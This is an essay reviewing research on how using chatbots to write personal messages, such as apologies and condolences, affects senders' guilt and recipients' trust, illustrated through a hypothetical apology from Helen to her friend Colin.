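Ownership may depend on what the AI changes as well as how much it writes. The 28 people in *Rewriting the Self* wrote about something stressful, then read a more hopeful version by GPT-4o, which was instructed to keep their style. They felt less ownership of the new version and found it less true to who they were at the time, but closer to who they wanted to be. These texts weren't going to be sent to anyone either. Helen might react the same way to an apology that makes her sound braver than she has been.

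Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, interviewed 19 professional writers, each of whom wrote two passages of about 200 words with suggestions from GPT-4. Most said the result was authentic as long as they had contributed more than the AI. They measured their contribution by their decisions about what to include, which one writer called "content gatekeeping", rather than by how many words they typed.

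This standard suits people who know what they want to say, and nearly all of these writers reported starting with some idea of the piece. It is less reassuring for Helen. The people Bhat and colleagues observed also decided what went into their text, but they often asked only whether they agreed with a suggestion. Helen could approve every line of an apology that way even if it contained nothing she had wanted to tell Colin.

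Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of the person's own writing for one of the two passages. Most of the writers preferred this personalised version, though many worried that they would accept more suggestions from an AI that sounded like them. On average they accepted no more, but individuals varied a lot. One accepted 71 per cent of the personalised suggestions and 20 per cent of the others.

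Thirty keen readers then compared passages by six of the writers. They liked the AI-assisted passages about as much as the unaided ones, and thought both AI versions kept the writer's voice at least moderately well. But they were reading strangers' work for pleasure, not personal messages from people they knew.

### Guilt about heartfelt messages

*Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which hundreds of people imagined sending messages such as birthday cards and love letters. They reported more guilt when they imagined that an AI had written the message than when they imagined writing it themselves.

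Givi and colleagues attribute the guilt to what they call a source-credit discrepancy, a gap between who wrote the message and who appears to have written it. Neither borrowed words alone nor the use of a machine seems to be the problem, since people felt no guilt about buying a card with a printed message, but felt as guilty about having a friend secretly write the message as about using an AI. According to the abstract of Danielle Hass's dissertation, *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* (2026), the guilt was stronger when the recipient was close to the sender and weaker when the message was never delivered.

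In an interview for TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living*, Hass distinguished this guilt from shame or embarrassment. Shame concerns how other people see you, while these senders felt they had broken their own standards. She thought telling the recipient would probably help, because it removes the false impression. But it could make things worse if Colin were hurt to learn that Helen hadn't written the apology herself.

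People who imagine a situation can misjudge how they would feel in it. After three days of silence, Helen might mostly feel relieved to have sent something. The experiments also concern messages that the AI wrote and the sender passed off as their own, while many people revise the AI's draft first. Baumler's participants became more willing to use AI for personal writing after trying it. This seems to conflict with the guilt findings, but those participants had worked on their drafts and were never going to send them, and Hass found less guilt over undelivered messages.

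Guilt also depends on what senders believe they contributed. If Helen edits the draft until it feels like hers, her guilt may disappear, even though Colin would be almost as wrong about who chose most of the words as if she had sent the draft unedited.

### Words or feelings?

People argued long before chatbots about whether a message is still the sender's own if they didn't write it. The University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* describes a scene in George Bernard Shaw's play *Candida* in which a character jokes about a machine that produces love letters, then wonders whether they would mean anything. Some people think a message is authentic if the sender has the feeling it expresses, while others think the sender must also have come up with the words.

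People who think the feeling behind a message matters most can point out that hardly anyone invents the words they use at a funeral. "I'm so sorry for your loss" is a stock phrase, and we don't call people insincere for saying it. Writing your own words doesn't guarantee sincerity either. A poet in Hwang's study had written articles for other people on subjects she had no feeling for, and was aware of being inauthentic even though she wrote them herself.

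If authenticity required well-chosen words of one's own, it would come more easily to articulate people, which seems unfair. Pursuit's *Don’t let AI give your eulogy* argues against using AI on such occasions, but accepts that it can be "a lifeline" for people who have dyslexia, are writing in a second or third language, or are under great stress. Wang and Luppi's users said that the feeling was already there, and they would add that their own clumsy sentences had misrepresented it.

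One reason to think the sender's own words matter is that the feeling may not be complete until the sender puts it into words. One of Hwang's writers described writing as a way of challenging your own biases and "constantly reshaping your worldview". Likewise, when Helen chooses between "I couldn't come" and "I didn't ask", she is also finding out whether she is sorry for what she did or only embarrassed about it. If she takes the wording from an AI draft, she may never find out.

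Readers also learn things from a person's own words that the person didn't plan to say. Another writer in the study valued even bad writing because it shows what "took up space in their mind and in their heart". If Helen writes an awkward sentence about the biscuits Colin's mother kept for her, he learns that she remembers the biscuits. The chatbot wrote its four paragraphs from a nine-word prompt. However moving they are, Colin can learn little more about Helen from them than he could from the prompt, except that she was willing to send them.

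Colin knows that Helen didn't write the verse printed in a card, so he doesn't read it for clues about her. If he believes that she wrote the four paragraphs, he will read them that way. Supporters of the feeling view can reply that he learns even less about her from a verse and nobody objects to cards, but a card doesn't give him a false belief about who chose the words. That belief would be harmless if only the feeling mattered. The guilt experiments suggest that senders understand the difference between the two, since they felt guilty about hidden help and not about cards.

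Each view is right only for some sentences. "I'm so sorry about your mum" can come from a card, a friend or a chatbot and still be sincere, because Helen is sorry and knows it. But she hasn't decided what to admit about her shift, so whoever words that part may decide for her. Once she has decided, the style matters much less. A stiff message full of semicolons that says "I could have swapped my shift and I didn't ask" would be more her own than a perfect imitation of her texts that says work kept her away.

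## How recipients judge a message they know was AI-assisted

Suppose Helen adds a line to her apology to Colin saying that a chatbot helped her write it. The rest of the apology is unchanged, but Colin now knows something about how she wrote it. In many experiments, researchers isolate the effect of this knowledge by showing everyone the same text, telling only some readers that AI helped with it, and comparing what the groups think of the sender.

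### Why effort counts

Colin has reason to care how Helen wrote the message, because effort is hard to fake. According to the theory of costly signalling, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi applied to mate choice in 1975, a signal is reliable if sending it isn't worthwhile for anyone who lacks the quality it is meant to show. Suppose Helen would spend a whole evening to keep Colin's friendship if she cares about him, but only ten minutes if she doesn't. If a decent apology takes an hour, she will write one only if she cares, so Colin can learn a lot from receiving it. If a chatbot can produce the same apology in a minute, she might send it either way, and he learns much less.

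Even a message that was easy to write can suggest that the sender meant it, if someone who didn't mean it would have found it harder to write. A friend who had thought about Colin's mother all week could describe those Thursdays in five minutes, while someone who had forgotten them couldn't describe them at all. A chatbot removes most of this difference in difficulty, except where the message needs a memory that only Helen has.

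Evidence from real job applications suggests that effort shows in writing. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examined workers' proposals to employers on an online platform. Before large language models, proposals were more relevant and better tailored to the job when workers had spent longer reading the advertisement and writing, though each extra minute helped less than the one before. The pattern held among proposals by the same worker, so it wasn't only that diligent people also write well. An employer could therefore roughly judge a worker's effort from the text, but a chatbot can now tailor a proposal, or an apology, in seconds.

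### Measuring what a message is worth as evidence

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked how an AI label affects a reader's opinion of the sender. Earlier studies had found that people who send thanks, greetings and apologies with an AI label seem less warm. Psychologists use "warmth" to mean having good intentions, which includes being kind and trustworthy. Readers might take the label as a sign that the sender is cold and calculating, or they might just treat the message as weaker evidence that the sender is warm.

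To separate these, Khadpe and colleagues measured signal diagnosticity, which is how strongly a message counts as evidence about the sender's character. They used an older formula from social psychology:

signal validity for warmth = P(message if warm) ÷ (P(message if warm) + P(message if cold))

P(message if warm) is the probability that a warm person would send such a message, and P(message if cold) is the same for a cold person. Nobody knows these probabilities, so readers rate each of them from 1 to 9 and the ratings take their place. Here is how one reader might rate Helen's apology, with invented numbers:

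| Helen's apology | A warm person would send it | A cold person would send it | Signal validity for warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 8 | 2 | 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.80 |
| AI label | 6 | 5 | 6 ÷ (6 + 5) = 0.55 |

A score of 0.5 means that the message doesn't help the reader tell whether the sender is warm or cold. A higher score means the message is evidence of warmth, and a lower score means it is evidence of coldness. The score falls mostly because a cold person could now have sent the same message. This reader doesn't think the label shows that Helen is cold.

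In the first study, 119 people in the United States imagined that they had planned a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John and that a community meeting had harshly criticised the plan. Each then read a text in which John either apologised for the changes he had suggested or blamed the participant for theirs. Half the texts carried the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". GPT-4 had written all of them, and the wording was the same with or without the label.

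The apology scored 0.75 on average without the label and 0.50 with it, so the labelled apology was no longer evidence of warmth. The label raised the average for the message of blame from 0.39 to 0.50, which meant that message was no longer evidence of coldness. However, only about 30 people read each version, so the change for the message of blame could be due to chance.

### Thanks, apologies, brags and blame

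In the second study, 280 people directly rated how warm John seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The study also included two new messages, one in which he thanked the reader for the fair's success and another in which he took the credit ("Feels good to be the mastermind").

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
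| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

The label made John seem less warm when he thanked or apologised, but not when he bragged or blamed. If readers held the use of AI against him, they should have rated him less warm for all four messages. The scores for bragging and blame had plenty of room to fall, since 4.08 is about the middle of the scale. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label weakens whatever the message would otherwise have shown about John, rather than making readers think worse of him for using AI.

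The two falls are large and clear. The paper's abstract also says that AI help makes a sender who blames someone look less cold, but both rises are small enough to be chance. Each difference has a margin of error of about half a point, so the study rules out a penalty for bragging as big as the one for apologising, but not a small one.

John also seemed warmer after sending the apology labelled as AI-assisted (4.75) than after blaming his friend without AI (4.08). But the study had no version in which he sent nothing, which is the comparison Helen most needs. After three days of silence, she may have to choose between apologising with a chatbot's help and not apologising at all, and the study can't show which would leave her better off.

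Khadpe and colleagues also asked the 139 people who saw a label why they thought John had used AI. They gave 145 reasons, since some people gave two. The most common, given 73 times, was that John needed help finding the words. Another 30 mentioned the sensitive subject and 22 a lack of time. Only 11 were that he was lazy, and nine that he didn't care about the other person or didn't want to give them credit. Most readers thus imagined someone like Wang and Luppi's users, who said they had the feeling but lacked the words.

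That is a fairly kind reading of John, but people who saw the label also thought him less competent. They rated him 4.09 on average on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.70 from those who didn't see it, and this drop didn't differ clearly between the four messages. Colin might still believe that Helen means well but decide that she is bad at saying so.

Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a stuttered apology may now repair a friendship better than an eloquent one, and that people may have to keep making their messages warmer to get the same effect. Both ideas are plausible if labels work as the researchers describe, but they didn't test either.

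### A wider penalty

Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) found harsher judgments in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. Across six studies, 3,935 British participants judged people who had handed tasks to AI, from writing computer code and planning a day to composing love letters, apology notes and wedding vows. Participants thought worse of the person, the person's motives and the work.

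The penalty was largest for the social tasks. A University of Kent summary, also titled *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, reports that people who used AI for personal messages seemed less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. They gave this impression even when they finished the message themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and were honest about it.

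In *Using AI for apologies could cause 'Canadian Sorry' to lose its soul*, Gonzales describes one version of a study in which a person asked AI only for ideas and feedback, didn't copy its words, and said so. Participants still rated the writer of a love letter, a vow or an apology as less moral, warm and authentic than someone who had used no AI. When the person used AI this way for code or a dinner recipe, participants didn't rate them as less moral or warm, but still thought they had made less effort.

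This is discouraging for Helen, because it suggests people would think less of her even if she only asked a chatbot for advice and wrote to Colin herself. Much of the finding fits the idea that AI labels merely dampen a message, though it seems to contradict it. Love letters, vows and apologies are all evidence of warmth, so weakening them should make the sender look less warm. Code isn't evidence of warmth, so a label has nothing to weaken. "Less moral" here also means less moral than a person who did the work alone, and participants might feel that way about someone they still liked. A message that makes its sender look bad, such as John's brag, is a better test, because the two explanations predict different results only for messages like that.

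The perceived laziness is harder to explain by dampening alone. When Helen says she used a chatbot, Colin has weaker evidence of her remorse and new evidence that she spent less time on the message. Claessens and colleagues think people care about lost effort mainly because it implies that the person is less authentic and cares less about the task. Colin wouldn't mind Helen saving twenty minutes on a parking appeal, but if she saves them on a message about his mother, he may wonder what else she wanted to do with the time.

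*A Costly Co-Pilot?* supports a broader penalty. In four studies across three countries, 1,219 people judged the moral character of individuals who completed a task with or without AI, and they judged the AI users to be worse. The effects were large, and the paper attributes them to perceived effort. If the tasks weren't themselves signs of good character, dampening can't explain that result.

The label probably weakens the message as evidence about the sender, while the decision to use AI becomes evidence too. For a warm message, both effects make the sender look worse, which would explain why researchers find the penalty so reliably there. For a cold one, they may partly cancel out. John's brag would then count slightly less against him, but he would also look slightly lazier, so how warm he seems would change little overall.

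The size of the second effect should depend on why readers think the person used AI. In ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press story, Claessens and the artist Olivia Tai suggest that AI could be justified for someone with dyslexia, or for a couple who don't share a native language. In those cases, needing help with the words isn't evidence of how much the sender cares. But this is a view about when people ought to use AI, and in the experiments, good reasons didn't remove the penalty for personal messages.

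### Would a friend's help be any better?

If readers object to AI help because the sender made less effort, they should also object to help from another person. Liu, Kang and Wei tested this in *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023). They asked 208 people to imagine a close friend who gave them support or advice, or celebrated their birthday. The friend did this alone, with help from AI or with help from another person.

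People thought a friend who had used AI had put in less effort than one who had acted alone. They also felt less satisfied with the friendship and less certain about the friend's commitment to it. The effects of getting help from another person did not differ significantly from those of using AI on any of these measures, and people thought the two kinds of help were about equally appropriate.

The result fits the guilt experiments described earlier, in which people felt as bad about secretly having a friend write their message as about secretly having an AI write it. It suggests that Colin would also mind learning that Helen's sister had written the apology. *What if I Use Help for This?*, by the same researchers (Wei, Kang and Liu), treats people online and AI tools both as outside help that may bring a friend's effort below what a close relationship calls for.

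But the experiment was too small to show that the two kinds of help are equivalent. Only about 23 people read each of the nine versions of the story, so a moderate difference between AI and human help could easily have gone unnoticed. Costly signalling gives some reason to expect a difference. To get her sister's help, Helen would have to explain what she had done and use up a favour, and Colin might give her credit for both. Claessens told the Associated Press that people already accept printed birthday cards and borrowed poems, but that something about how effortless AI is puts them off.

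### How much AI, and in what kind of message

The studies so far mostly compare messages written with some AI help to messages written with none. In a 2022 study of emails by Yihe Liu and colleagues, readers believed that AI had written none, part or all of an email. They trusted the email less the more AI they thought was involved, according to the review in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*. Khadpe and colleagues add that senders of invitations and condolences seemed less warm when the email appeared AI-assisted. Helen's message is both a condolence and an apology, and both parts could be received less well if it appears AI-assisted.

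Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) used a finer scale of AI involvement in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. They gave each of 261 people in Japan four texts, such as a thank-you letter, a diary entry or a news report, and asked for their impressions of the author. They then told the readers that a certain percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, was "generated or edited by AI" and highlighted those sentences. The readers answered the same questions again and explained any change. The researchers analysed 990 of the 1,044 pairs of ratings, dropping some at random so that every combination of text and percentage counted equally.

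Trust, perceived caring, competence, liking and the wish for further contact all fell as the stated share of AI rose. In letters to other people (catching up with an old friend, thanking someone, encouraging a friend in hospital), trust fell about a third of a point more per question on a seven-point scale than in factual writing, and caring and liking fell about half a point more. The kind of writing made no detectable difference to whether readers wanted more contact with the author.

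Nakano and colleagues put the apology letter in a different group, persuasive writing, with a political speech and a comment on a news article. Persuasive writing as a whole did no worse than factual writing on trust, caring or liking, but the average may hide a larger drop for the apology. After learning that AI had written about two of the letter's twenty or so sentences, one reader wrote, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere." Another, reading the letter to the friend in hospital, "just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice".

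Perceived competence followed a different pattern, with AI use lowering it on average for both letters and factual writing, but less for letters. Nakano and colleagues say that AI use boosted the perceived competence of letter writers, but this is true only relative to factual writing. Readers seem to forgive a friend for needing help with a letter more easily than they forgive an expert for needing help with the facts.

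Readers who said they knew more about AI were more forgiving. For example, those who rated themselves good at recognising AI lost less trust in the author when the AI's share was high. Familiarity with AI made less difference than the kind of writing did. If Colin used chatbots every day, he would probably be more relaxed about Helen using one, but he might still expect her to write a letter like this one herself.

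Many readers didn't mind the use of AI. Excluding 58 comments from people who were pleased to learn that a text contained no AI, 339 of 871 comments (39 per cent) were neutral or positive. The most common view among these was that AI had played a suitable supporting role, usually in texts where its stated share was below half. The proportion was nearly the same for letters to other people (55 of 144 comments), although opinions of the author fell further for letters.

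The 132 complaints about style may be the most revealing. Readers called the writing mechanical or unnatural once they had learned about the AI. But an AI had written every sentence of every text, including the ones readers believed a person had written, and a person had made only light corrections. The label evidently changed how the prose sounded to readers. Colin might likewise reread a sentence in Helen's message that he had found touching and decide that it was a bit stiff.

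The design may exaggerate these changes, because people who answer the same questions before and after learning one new fact can guess that the researchers expect different answers. Khadpe's readers each saw only one version of one message, so they had less reason to guess this, but the penalty for thanks and apologies appeared in that study too.

### A study that found no effect

*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* is the main exception. In this 2024 study, 26 volunteers, mostly university students in science and technology, each read 18 short texts. A third of the texts were labelled as written with AI help, a third as written without it, and the rest had no label. The volunteers rated each message from 0 to 10 for its tone, its clarity and how well it conveyed what the writer meant. None of the ratings differed significantly between labels.

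The title claims more than that. Messages labelled as AI-assisted scored slightly lower on all three questions than those labelled as written without AI. The gap in clarity was 0.33 points, with a margin of error from 0.18 in favour of the AI label to 0.84 against it. With so few volunteers, the study could have missed a drop of more than half a point.

It also had participants rate the message, whereas the studies that found a penalty mostly had them rate the sender. Khadpe and colleagues point out that these two judgments can differ. We may find a friend's hurried, typo-filled text annoying to read and still think the friend is kind. Similarly, Colin could agree that Helen's apology was clear and positive in tone but think less of her for how she had written it.

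The topics also differed. The 18 texts asked for advice, passed on gossip, discussed television or arranged to meet, and most such messages reveal little about whether the sender cares. A text asking which laptop to buy is hardly evidence of warmth, so an AI label can do little to make the sender seem less warm. The null result is therefore compatible with the other findings. It is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses AI to arrange a meeting, but it gives Helen no reason to expect the same indifference.

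Another explanation in the paper is that AI had become so common among students that they no longer reacted to it. If so, the penalty should shrink as more people use chatbots. But Claessens and colleagues still found a penalty in 2025, and so did Nakano and colleagues.

### Imagined friends

Nearly all of these results come from vignettes, short stories in which the reader imagines receiving a message or judges a stranger. The people who rate John have no history with him beyond a sentence saying that their "bond has grown strong over time", whereas Colin has known Helen since school.

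The signal-validity formula shows why this could matter. For a stranger who starts out thinking Helen equally likely to be warm or cold, the score is the probability they would give, after reading the message, that she is warm. If we treat the invented ratings above as probabilities, that is 80 per cent without a label and 55 per cent with one. Now suppose Colin starts out 90 per cent sure that she is warm, which is odds of 9 to 1. The unlabelled apology multiplies those odds by 8 ÷ 2, which makes him 97 per cent sure. The labelled one multiplies them by 6 ÷ 5, which makes him 92 per cent sure. The label therefore lowers the probability by 25 points for the stranger but only about six for Colin.

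Colin might be less generous this week. He may be confident that Helen is generally kind but unsure whether she is sorry about Friday, in which case her message is most of the evidence he has. He also expects more effort from her than from a stranger. An experiment with an imaginary friend could therefore overstate or understate the damage to a real friendship.

Vignettes also leave out any improvement the AI might have made to the message. Researchers keep the text the same to isolate the effect of the label, but Helen is choosing between two different texts. Suppose readers would rate her own curt draft 4.5 for warmth, and the chatbot's version 5.8 without a label and 4.75 with one. Her message would then seem slightly warmer if she used the chatbot, even if she admitted it. Khadpe's experiment can't show how often that happens, because nobody in it read a message that a person had written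 alone.

Opinions on a seven-point scale may not affect what anyone does, either. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested behaviour with real money, though the task had nothing to do with messages. People in one group each earned a £1 bonus for counting emojis in five grids, and some of them used answers from an AI. Then 491 people from across Britain each received 40p and could spend some of it to destroy the first group's bonuses, with each penny destroying 5p. They gained nothing by doing so. On average they destroyed 36 per cent of the bonus of someone who had used AI for all five grids, and a smaller share if the person had used AI less.

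That cost them about 7p each, so we shouldn't make too much of it. Some people in games like this destroy others' money for no apparent reason. The AI users had also earned the same pay for less work, so some participants may have been objecting to the unfairness. Helen isn't competing with Colin for a bonus. But the experiment shows that some people will pay to act on their disapproval of AI use.

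To study real friendships, researchers would need to track what recipients do. They could recruit people about to send a difficult message, randomly assign them to write it alone or to write it with AI and disclose that, then record whether the friend replied, how warmly, and whether the two were still in touch a month later. But few people would let a researcher decide how they write something as personal as an apology for missing a funeral. Studying existing messages, as *Making Talk Cheap* did with job proposals, would avoid that problem, and an app could record how long the sender spent writing and how the recipient replied. However, the recipient would have to agree to share their replies, and asking them to join a study of AI-written apologies would probably make them wonder whether AI wrote the one they had just received.

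## Hidden use, false suspicion and disclosure

Helen probably won't mention in her message that she used a chatbot, so Colin will have to guess. He can judge from the message, what he knows of her and his ideas about how AI writes, but he could still trust an apology that a chatbot wrote or doubt one that she wrote herself.

A scripted message can mislead Colin into forgiving Helen because of a sentence she barely read. But if he doubts a message she wrote herself, he treats her unfairly, and she can't easily clear herself because hardly anyone keeps drafts of a text to a friend. If he becomes more suspicious, fewer scripted messages will fool him, but he will also doubt more messages that people wrote themselves.

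### What a suspicious phrase is worth

Suppose that 100 people send Colin messages of sympathy and that AI drafted 20 of them. He treats polished phrases such as "with deepest sympathy" as a sign of AI. They appear in 60 per cent of the AI drafts and in 15 per cent of the messages that people wrote themselves. (All these figures are invented.)

| | AI drafted it | The sender wrote it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
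| Has a polished phrase | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Has none | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The phrases are four times as common in AI drafts, yet Colin would be wrong about half of the 24 people he suspected. Far more people wrote their own messages than used AI, so the small share of them who used the phrases were as numerous as the AI users he caught. Eight of the 76 messages he trusted, or about 11 per cent, came from an AI.

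Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds of AI after seeing the cue = odds before × (rate of the cue in AI drafts ÷ rate in people's own messages)

Here the odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and multiplying by 60 ÷ 15 gives 1, an even chance. If AI had drafted half of the messages, Colin's suspicions based on the same phrases would be right 80 per cent of the time, but 32 per cent of the messages he trusted would also be AI drafts. As more people use AI, readers are more often right to suspect a message and more often wrong to trust one, even if they get no better at spotting AI.

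Colin can judge Helen's message more reliably than a distant cousin's because he knows how she writes. If she would use such a phrase in only 1 per cent of her own messages, the odds that she used AI become 0.25 × 60, or 15 to 1, and he can be about 94 per cent sure that she did. He could still be wrong if she had copied the phrase from a sympathy card because she didn't trust her own words.

### Readers who never think of AI

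This only matters if it occurs to Colin that AI might have been used. Zhu and Molnar ran two experiments to test whether people think of AI when nobody mentions it, and Molnar summarises them in The Conversation's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was written by AI*. They showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-generated messages, such as an apology sent by email. They told one group that a person had written the message, another that AI had, and a third that it could be either. The fourth group was told nothing about who wrote it, as in ordinary life.

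People who were told nothing about how the message was written thought as well of the sender as people who believed a human had written it. Those who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than those who never used it, although they should have known how easily it writes an apology. When the researchers told them that the sender had used AI, the frequent users were only slightly more forgiving than those who never used it.

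*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) found the same trust in a more public setting. In the study, 214 people who didn't know that AI was involved rated real posts from before 2020 and versions that AI had rewritten. Their average trust in the two kinds differed by less than 0.02 points on a five-point scale.

For some of the posts, Joos and colleagues told the AI to add an idea that the writer hadn't included. Readers found these posts more trustworthy than ones the AI had only refined. Hidden AI help can therefore earn people credit for thoughts they never had, which is a bigger problem in an apology than in a post about marketing.

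In both studies, people read messages from strangers or fictional senders, so they had no earlier messages to compare them with. Colin might notice a sudden change in how Helen writes, but grief or embarrassment could explain a stiff message just as well as AI use could.

### The replicant effect

People become much less trusting once somebody raises the possibility of AI. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed this in *How the Perception that Profile Text was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness*. They asked Americans to imagine looking for an Airbnb and to rate hosts' trustworthiness from 0 to 100 based on their profiles. People had written all of the profiles, regardless of what the researchers told participants.

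In the first of three experiments, some participants believed that AI had written every profile, while others believed the hosts had. Both groups gave the hosts an average trust rating of 66.64. In the second, everyone was told that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more strongly participants suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host.

That pattern could arise because people suspect AI when they already distrust a host. The third experiment therefore used profiles that other readers had judged typical of AI or of humans. Participants who thought hosts had written all the profiles trusted the AI-like ones slightly more. Among participants who were told the set was mixed, trust in the AI-like profiles fell by about three points relative to the others. It fell by more than four if the profiles carried labels, and by five if participants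 had to guess the source before rating the host.

Jakesch, French and colleagues call this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. The people who were distrusted had all written their own profiles. The drop in trust was modest, and choosing a host is very different from reading a friend's apology. Still, the effect suggests how Colin could come to doubt an honest message. He might read a news story about AI-written condolences, then reread Helen's text and notice how neat it is.

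The identical ratings in the first experiment suggest that people distrust a host for using AI only when other hosts do not use it. If every host uses AI, people learn nothing about a particular host from its use. Distrust might therefore fade if nearly everybody had AI write their messages, but Colin would then also have less reason to be moved by any of them.

### Telling AI text from human text

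Suspicion would do less damage if people could recognise AI text, but when GPT-3 was current they mostly couldn't. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), 4,600 people judged whether AI had written descriptions like those on dating, job and lodging sites. In the three main experiments they were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much.

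People agreed with each other more than chance would predict, because they relied on the same misleading cues. They took mentions of family and words such as "I" as signs of a human author, but AI used these just as much. They slightly associated bad grammar with AI, though it was a sign of human writing. Nonsense and repetition did point to AI, and judging by those alone would have raised accuracy to 58.8 per cent. Current chatbots seldom write nonsense, so these cues probably help less now.

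The researchers also selected AI descriptions that had the features people associate with human writing. Readers judged these to be human-written 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for descriptions that people wrote. An AI-written message about Colin's mother and her kitchen might therefore seem more human to a stranger than Helen's own stiff paragraph.

People did little better at recognising AI writing in a more recent study. After the ratings, Joos and colleagues showed people the same posts again and asked whether a human had written each one without AI. Three-quarters of the posts were AI versions, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma 3, a small Google model. People answered correctly 49.1 per cent of the time, incorrectly 37.7 per cent of the time, and otherwise said they didn't know. Someone who assumed every post involved AI would have been right 75 per cent of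 the time.

They recognised 43 per cent of the AI versions and wrongly suspected 22 per cent of the originals. If we again assume that AI drafted 20 per cent of the messages, Bayes' rule implies that only about 32 per cent of the messages readers suspected would be AI-drafted. Telling the AI not to sound like AI didn't help to hide it, since people caught 44.6 per cent of those versions, compared with 38.7 per cent of the ones it was only asked to refine.

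Strangers wrote these posts and AI reworked them. Reworked posts may be harder to spot than ones AI writes from scratch. No comparable test has asked people to judge messages from their own friends.

Detection software doesn't solve the problem either. Joos and colleagues cite research in which detectors performed poorly on text that AI had edited rather than generated, and an audit that found many false positives. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of AI drafts and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of people's own messages. Among Colin's 100 messages, it would flag 16 AI drafts and four messages that people wrote themselves, so one accusation in five would be false. Short messages also give a detector little evidence, and the "double erasure" that Malik and Awan warn of would make a rewritten one even harder to identify.

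### Who comes under suspicion

When people can't tell from the text whether AI was used, they may judge by who the writer is. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, tested this with press releases supposedly by freelance writers. People had written all the releases, but in half of them the researchers replaced some ordinary words with showier ones, such as "affable villagers" for "friendly villagers". They varied the writer's name and photograph and told participants that the freelancers might have used AI.

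| Writer's apparent identity | Share of judgments that suspected AI |
|---|---|
| Man / woman | 42.2% / 35.3% |
| White / Black | 40.2% / 37.2% |
| East Asian / White American | 42.0% / 35.1% |

The difference between men and women was statistically significant and came mainly from the showier texts. The difference between White and Black writers could easily be chance. East Asian writers drew more suspicion than White Americans in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for writing style. The study therefore gives some reason to worry that people who seem to be writing in a second language face more suspicion, but doesn't firmly establish it.

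Participants were less willing to hire writers they suspected of using AI. This was true for every group, including writers who had used none. Participants put their likelihood of hiring a writer at about 75 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the text, and at about 40 when they were sure AI had. Part of this gap may arise because people suspect AI when they already dislike the writing.

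The consequences can be worse outside an experiment. In PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, Molnar says that some university teachers have become overzealous and see AI in writing that may be entirely human. Some students have sued after colleges failed or expelled them over suspected AI use. Molnar contrasts this vigilance with the lack of suspicion he found among the public, so Helen may be more likely to face a false accusation if Colin marks students' essays.

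### When people find out

Some of the best-known discoveries of hidden AI use involve people who were grieving or in distress. In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the online peer-support service Koko, announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3 to help volunteers answer about 4,000 people. By his account, recipients rated the AI-assisted replies higher than those people wrote alone, and response times halved. But Koko soon withdrew the feature because, Morris said, it stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write the replies.

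Koko's experience suggests that a message can comfort someone until they learn that AI helped write it. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because Morris reported it in a series of posts rather than a detailed study. Critics also questioned whether Koko had properly obtained consent, and some of the reaction may have been to being in an experiment rather than to the use of AI.

A month later, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about the fatal shootings at Michigan State University. A line at the end credited ChatGPT as a source for the text. Students objected, and an associate dean apologised and called the use of ChatGPT poor judgment. Disclosure alone therefore doesn't prevent offence, even in an official email, which few people expect to express one person's feelings. But the students who complained don't represent everyone who read the email,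 and we can't tell from this case how they would have reacted to the same text written without AI.

Therapists' clients have more reason to expect personal attention. In 2025 the journalist Laurie Clarke reported in *MIT Technology Review* on clients who had caught their therapists using ChatGPT. One therapist accidentally shared his screen during a video session, and his client watched him enter the client's words and pick from the answers. Another client received a condolence message about a dog's death with a trace of the AI exchange still at the top. Both clients found out through a technical slip, and clients who never find out can't report it, so these cases don't show how many therapists do this. Therapists, unlike Helen, also have a duty of confidentiality, so some of the clients' anger may have been about their words being shared with ChatGPT.

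The Daily Dot's *Woman Gets Love Letters From Her Date* (2026) describes a Reddit post by a woman whose date sent her long good-morning texts written by ChatGPT. She asked him to "text me as you". He said he didn't know how to express his feelings without it, but agreed to stop. This is one unverified account of a new relationship, but it shows that discovery can lead to a conversation instead of a break-up.

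### The cost of telling and of being caught

If Helen admits to using the chatbot, Colin will probably think her less warm, as readers do when a message is labelled as AI-written. If she says nothing, he will probably never suspect, but he may feel worse if he finds out later.

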